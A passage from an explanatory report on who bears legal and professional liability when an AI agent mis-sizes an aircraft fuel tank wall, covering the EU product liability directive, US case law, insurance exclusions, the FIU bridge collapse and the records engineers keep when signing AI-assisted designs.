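The airline cannot claim for its wrecked aircraft under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It has to rely on its purchase contract, its insurance or national negligence law.

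In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In many states, the mechanics could show that the design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. For the tank, that alternative is a wall 1.07 mm thicker, which adds 15 kg per metre. The agent's role would hardly affect the claim against the manufacturer, but it could greatly affect the manufacturer's attempt to recover the money from others.

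### Claims against the software companies

The new EU directive expressly defines software as a product, unlike the 1985 text. Its preamble adds that a developer of AI systems should count as a manufacturer, as the legal information service DataGuidance (2024) notes. The mechanics could therefore also sue the integrator or the model developer, but their case would be much harder because the tank contains no AI and they would have to show that the agent was defective and that its defect caused the tank to burst two years later.

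A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how its maker presents it and how people can be expected to use it. Advertising is therefore evidence of whether a product is defective. An integrator that promised "certification-ready pressure vessels" would struggle to argue that nobody should have relied on the wall thickness. A developer that sold a general-purpose model with a warning to check its output is in a stronger position.

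If the court did find the agent defective, the directive would not allow it to reduce the manufacturer's liability because a third party, here the supplier's engineer, contributed to the harm by missing the error. Human review would therefore protect the integrator less than the integrator expects. The engineer's failure would matter later, when the companies decided how much each would pay.

The directive could apply more directly if the agent's output went straight to the factory. It treats a digital manufacturing file, which contains the information needed to make an object on automated machinery, as a product. If the agent wrote a file that controlled the machine forming the tank's wall, the company that supplied the file could be liable for it as a manufacturer. A wall thickness in a report that a person reads would probably not count as such a file.

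The directive leaves a gap for open-weight models because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group released the model for free, the mechanics could not use the directive against the group, but the supplier that used the model would still be liable for its tank.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. The outcome of a claim like the airline's for its aircraft therefore still depends on the negligence law of each member state.

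US courts have not settled whether a wrong answer from software is a defective product. Two older cases from the same federal appeals court show the difficulty. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which followed an airliner crash at Las Vegas, the court accepted that a landing chart was a defective product because its graphics were misleading, even though its figures were correct. In *Winter v. Putnam* (1991), it refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after readers used it to identify mushrooms and fell ill from eating them. The court distinguished the book's ideas from a chart, which it called a technical tool, and suggested that faulty software might be closer to the chart.

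An agent that returns a wall thickness resembles the chart more than the book, since engineers use it as an instrument. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. A developer could argue that "2.56 mm" is an expressed idea. It could also argue that a trained engineer stood between its software and the mechanics. That second argument carries more weight in many US states than it would under the EU directive.

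NSPE (2023) goes further, arguing in a position statement that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. For the tank, the integrator's lead developer would then have a personal duty similar to the signing engineer's. This is a professional body's proposal, and developers of sizing agents do not generally need an engineering licence.

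### Developers' terms and insurance exclusions

Contracts usually move responsibility towards the company that uses the agent. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in certain areas, including critical infrastructure and product safety components. The supplier could argue that it complied because a person reviewed the wall, but the developer could reply that 15 minutes with a summary was not a review. Commercial terms also commonly cap the developer's liability at about a year's fees and require customers to evaluate the output themselves. If the supplier paid €40,000 a year and the accident cost €30 million, such a cap would limit its recovery to about 0.1 per cent of the loss.

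These terms do not bind the mechanics. The European Union's directive prevents manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe to an injured person. It does let a small software firm and a manufacturer that builds the firm's software into a product agree that the manufacturer will not seek to recover compensation from the firm. That provision covers software integrated into a product, so it would not clearly apply to an agent that stays on an engineer's computer.

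Insurance may leave the supplier more exposed than its contracts do. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has offered an optional clause that lets insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and company directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Whether such a clause would exclude a claim over the tank depends on the clause's wording and on how closely a court connects the burst wall to the agent.

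Professional liability insurance normally covers claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the engineer did the work. If the supplier sized the tank in 2026 and accepted an AI exclusion in 2029, a claim in 2030 could be uninsured even though the 2026 policy had no such exclusion. The supplier therefore has to check whether each renewal still covers its old designs.

The company also needs to tell its insurer how it uses agents. After the Florida bridge collapse, two of FIGG's insurers asked a court to declare that they owed nothing for damage caused by any joint venture between FIGG and the builder, because nobody had disclosed a joint venture to them. An insurer that learned about a company's agents only after an accident could make the same argument.

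### What happened after the Florida collapse

The bridge collapse at Florida International University shows who is sanctioned when everyone involved is human. In July 2020, the US transport department suspended FIGG Bridge Engineers and its engineer of record, Denney Pate, from federally funded work and proposed a long-term ban. Both asked a court to stop the suspensions, and FIGG blamed the builder for damaging the span during the move and not communicating how serious the cracks were. The court refused, according to ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*. In 2021, the government barred the firm from federally funded projects until 2029.

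In June 2022, more than four years after the collapse, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2022) recorded that it had accepted Pate's surrender of his Florida licence and his agreement not to apply again. The board therefore never had to decide at a contested hearing how much checking responsible charge had required of him.

In September 2023, the government also proposed the same ban for nine affiliated companies that had not designed the bridge and for their owner, Linda Figg, citing shared ownership, offices and managers. They sued, arguing that the government had no evidence they had taken part in the errors (WFSU, *Tallahassee companies are in a legal fight over the FIU bridge collapse*, 2024). A judge first dismissed their case (WMNF, *A judge rejects a lawsuit filed by companies affiliated with a firm*, 2024), but later let it proceed and set a trial for October 2025 (WLRN,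 2025). By April 2026 the dispute had reached a federal appeals court, according to Justia's listing of *Linda Figg, et al v. Federal Highway Administration, et al* (2026).

The builder, Munilla Construction Management, sought bankruptcy protection in March 2019 and two months later agreed to a settlement worth up to $42 million with the victims and their families. The workplace safety agency proposed fines totaling only $86,658 for five companies. A criminal investigation was still open more than three years after the collapse, when the Miami Herald asked the state attorney's office why it was taking so long.

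For a company that sizes structures with agents, the ban is the most worrying sanction, because eight years without federal work can cost a bridge designer far more than a fine. The government banned the firm as well as pursuing the person who signed.

### Early cases about AI in expert work

No licensing board or court appears to have published a decision on an engineer's liability for a design that an AI agent sized. The closest cases concern expert witnesses, who explain failures rather than design products.

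Victims of a factory explosion in Houston, Texas, sued several companies, including the manufacturer 3M. The explosion killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes, according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that an expert hired by 3M had used ChatGPT to create more than 80 per cent of his report. His prompts became public, and in one he told ChatGPT to show that 3M bore no fault, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). The prompts did more damage than the use of AI itself because they suggested that he had chosen his conclusion before doing the analysis.

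A federal court in New York was more lenient with an expert who testified about how to fasten an axe head to its handle. He had finished his report, based on decades of engineering experience, before he consulted ChatGPT. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that the court allowed his testimony because he had used ChatGPT only to confirm an opinion he already held.

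In June 2026, a US appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months because he filed a brief with AI-invented material and made false statements about his use of AI. The immigration courts imposed the same suspension (Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026)).

These cases are few, and none binds an engineering board, but they suggest that an engineer's records will matter more than whether the engineer used an agent. For the tank, a saved instruction to "get the wall under 2.6 mm" would look much worse than a request for the thinnest wall that met every requirement. It would help if the engineer had first written down an independent estimate.

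### Clear responsibility or a moral crumple zone

Beyond Aero requires a named engineer to sign every output of its agents, and many engineering bodies favour the same approach. If nobody signs, the supplier can blame the integrator, the integrator can blame the model, and an injured person may spend years finding the right defendant. Signing also gives engineers a reason to check the numbers, because an error could end their careers. Engineers have long signed for work by juniors and computer programs without repeating it line by line.

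When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had only limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although automation had shaped both the situation and their skills.

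In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had done too little to manage the known risk of inattentive drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A design engineer usually has more control than these operators. The engineer who signed for the tank had no emergency to deal with and could have looked up one number before approving the wall. But the engineer would have had to know which number to look up. If the agent delivered 60 calculations that week, each with 40 inputs, the wrong strength was one of 2,400 inputs.

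The strict definition of responsible charge does not resolve the dispute either. An engineer who could not have checked the work should not have sealed it, so a licensing board can fault the engineer for signing even if the employer made proper checking impossible. The firm that reviewed the Florida bridge for a reduced fee could likewise have refused to certify the plans, so blaming it is fair. But if clients keep buying reviews at that price, the next firm may also certify an incomplete check.

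Product liability helps the mechanics, who can recover damages from the companies without proving anything about the engineer. It does less for the engineer, who still faces discipline, dismissal and possibly prosecution. Elish's criticism is strongest where an authority punishes the person who signed without examining the workload, tools and deadline, and weakest where that person had the data and the time, and could have refused. A signature is a reasonable way to assign responsibility only to the extent that the employer provided the data, the time and the freedom to refuse.

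### The records, time and authority behind a signature

The most useful records show what the engineer knew at the moment of signing. For the tank, the supplier should keep:

- the version of the specification, including the 400 °C operating temperature
- the model version, the instructions and the full log of tool calls
- the source of each strength value and the temperature at which it applies
- the engineer's own estimate, saved before opening the agent's report
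- changes, doubts and refusals, with the name of whoever overruled them

With these records, an investigator could tell a model error from a wrong specification or an ignored warning. Without them, the only clear fact in the file is who signed, and that person will tend to get the blame. The log also affects the companies' position in court. If the mechanics present a plausible claim, the EU directive allows the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the supplier refuses, the court will presume that the tank was defective. A company that deleted the log may have nothing to disclose, but it will also have little to rebut the mechanics' evidence.

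These files have to last for decades, because an injured person normally loses the right to compensation only ten years after the individual product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the supplier signs the design in 2027 and the last aircraft with that tank is sold in 2040, claims could arrive until 2050, or until 2065 for slow-appearing injuries. The supplier needs its own copy of the logs, since a software vendor may delete its copy within weeks and may no longer exist in 2050.

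An employer can calculate how many signatures it can honestly ask its engineers for. If a proper review of a critical wall takes two hours and an engineer has 30 hours a week for reviews, the limit is 15 walls a week. If the agent produces 60 a week, the company can hire three more reviewers, delay 45 walls or use the agent for less critical parts. The company should record which manager made that decision, because it affects the chance of catching an error as much as anything the engineer does.

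An engineer has authority over a design if they can reject it and the rejection holds. OceanGate's director of engineering had no such authority, and lost the job soon after refusing to approve the Titan's expeditions. US aviation law now protects delegated engineers from some of this pressure, but an ordinary employee at a tank supplier usually depends on company policy for protection. The supplier can require that a second senior engineer, who is not responsible for the project's budget or schedule, agree before anyone overrules a rejection. It can also lock the release system so that a manager cannot send a rejected wall design to the factory.
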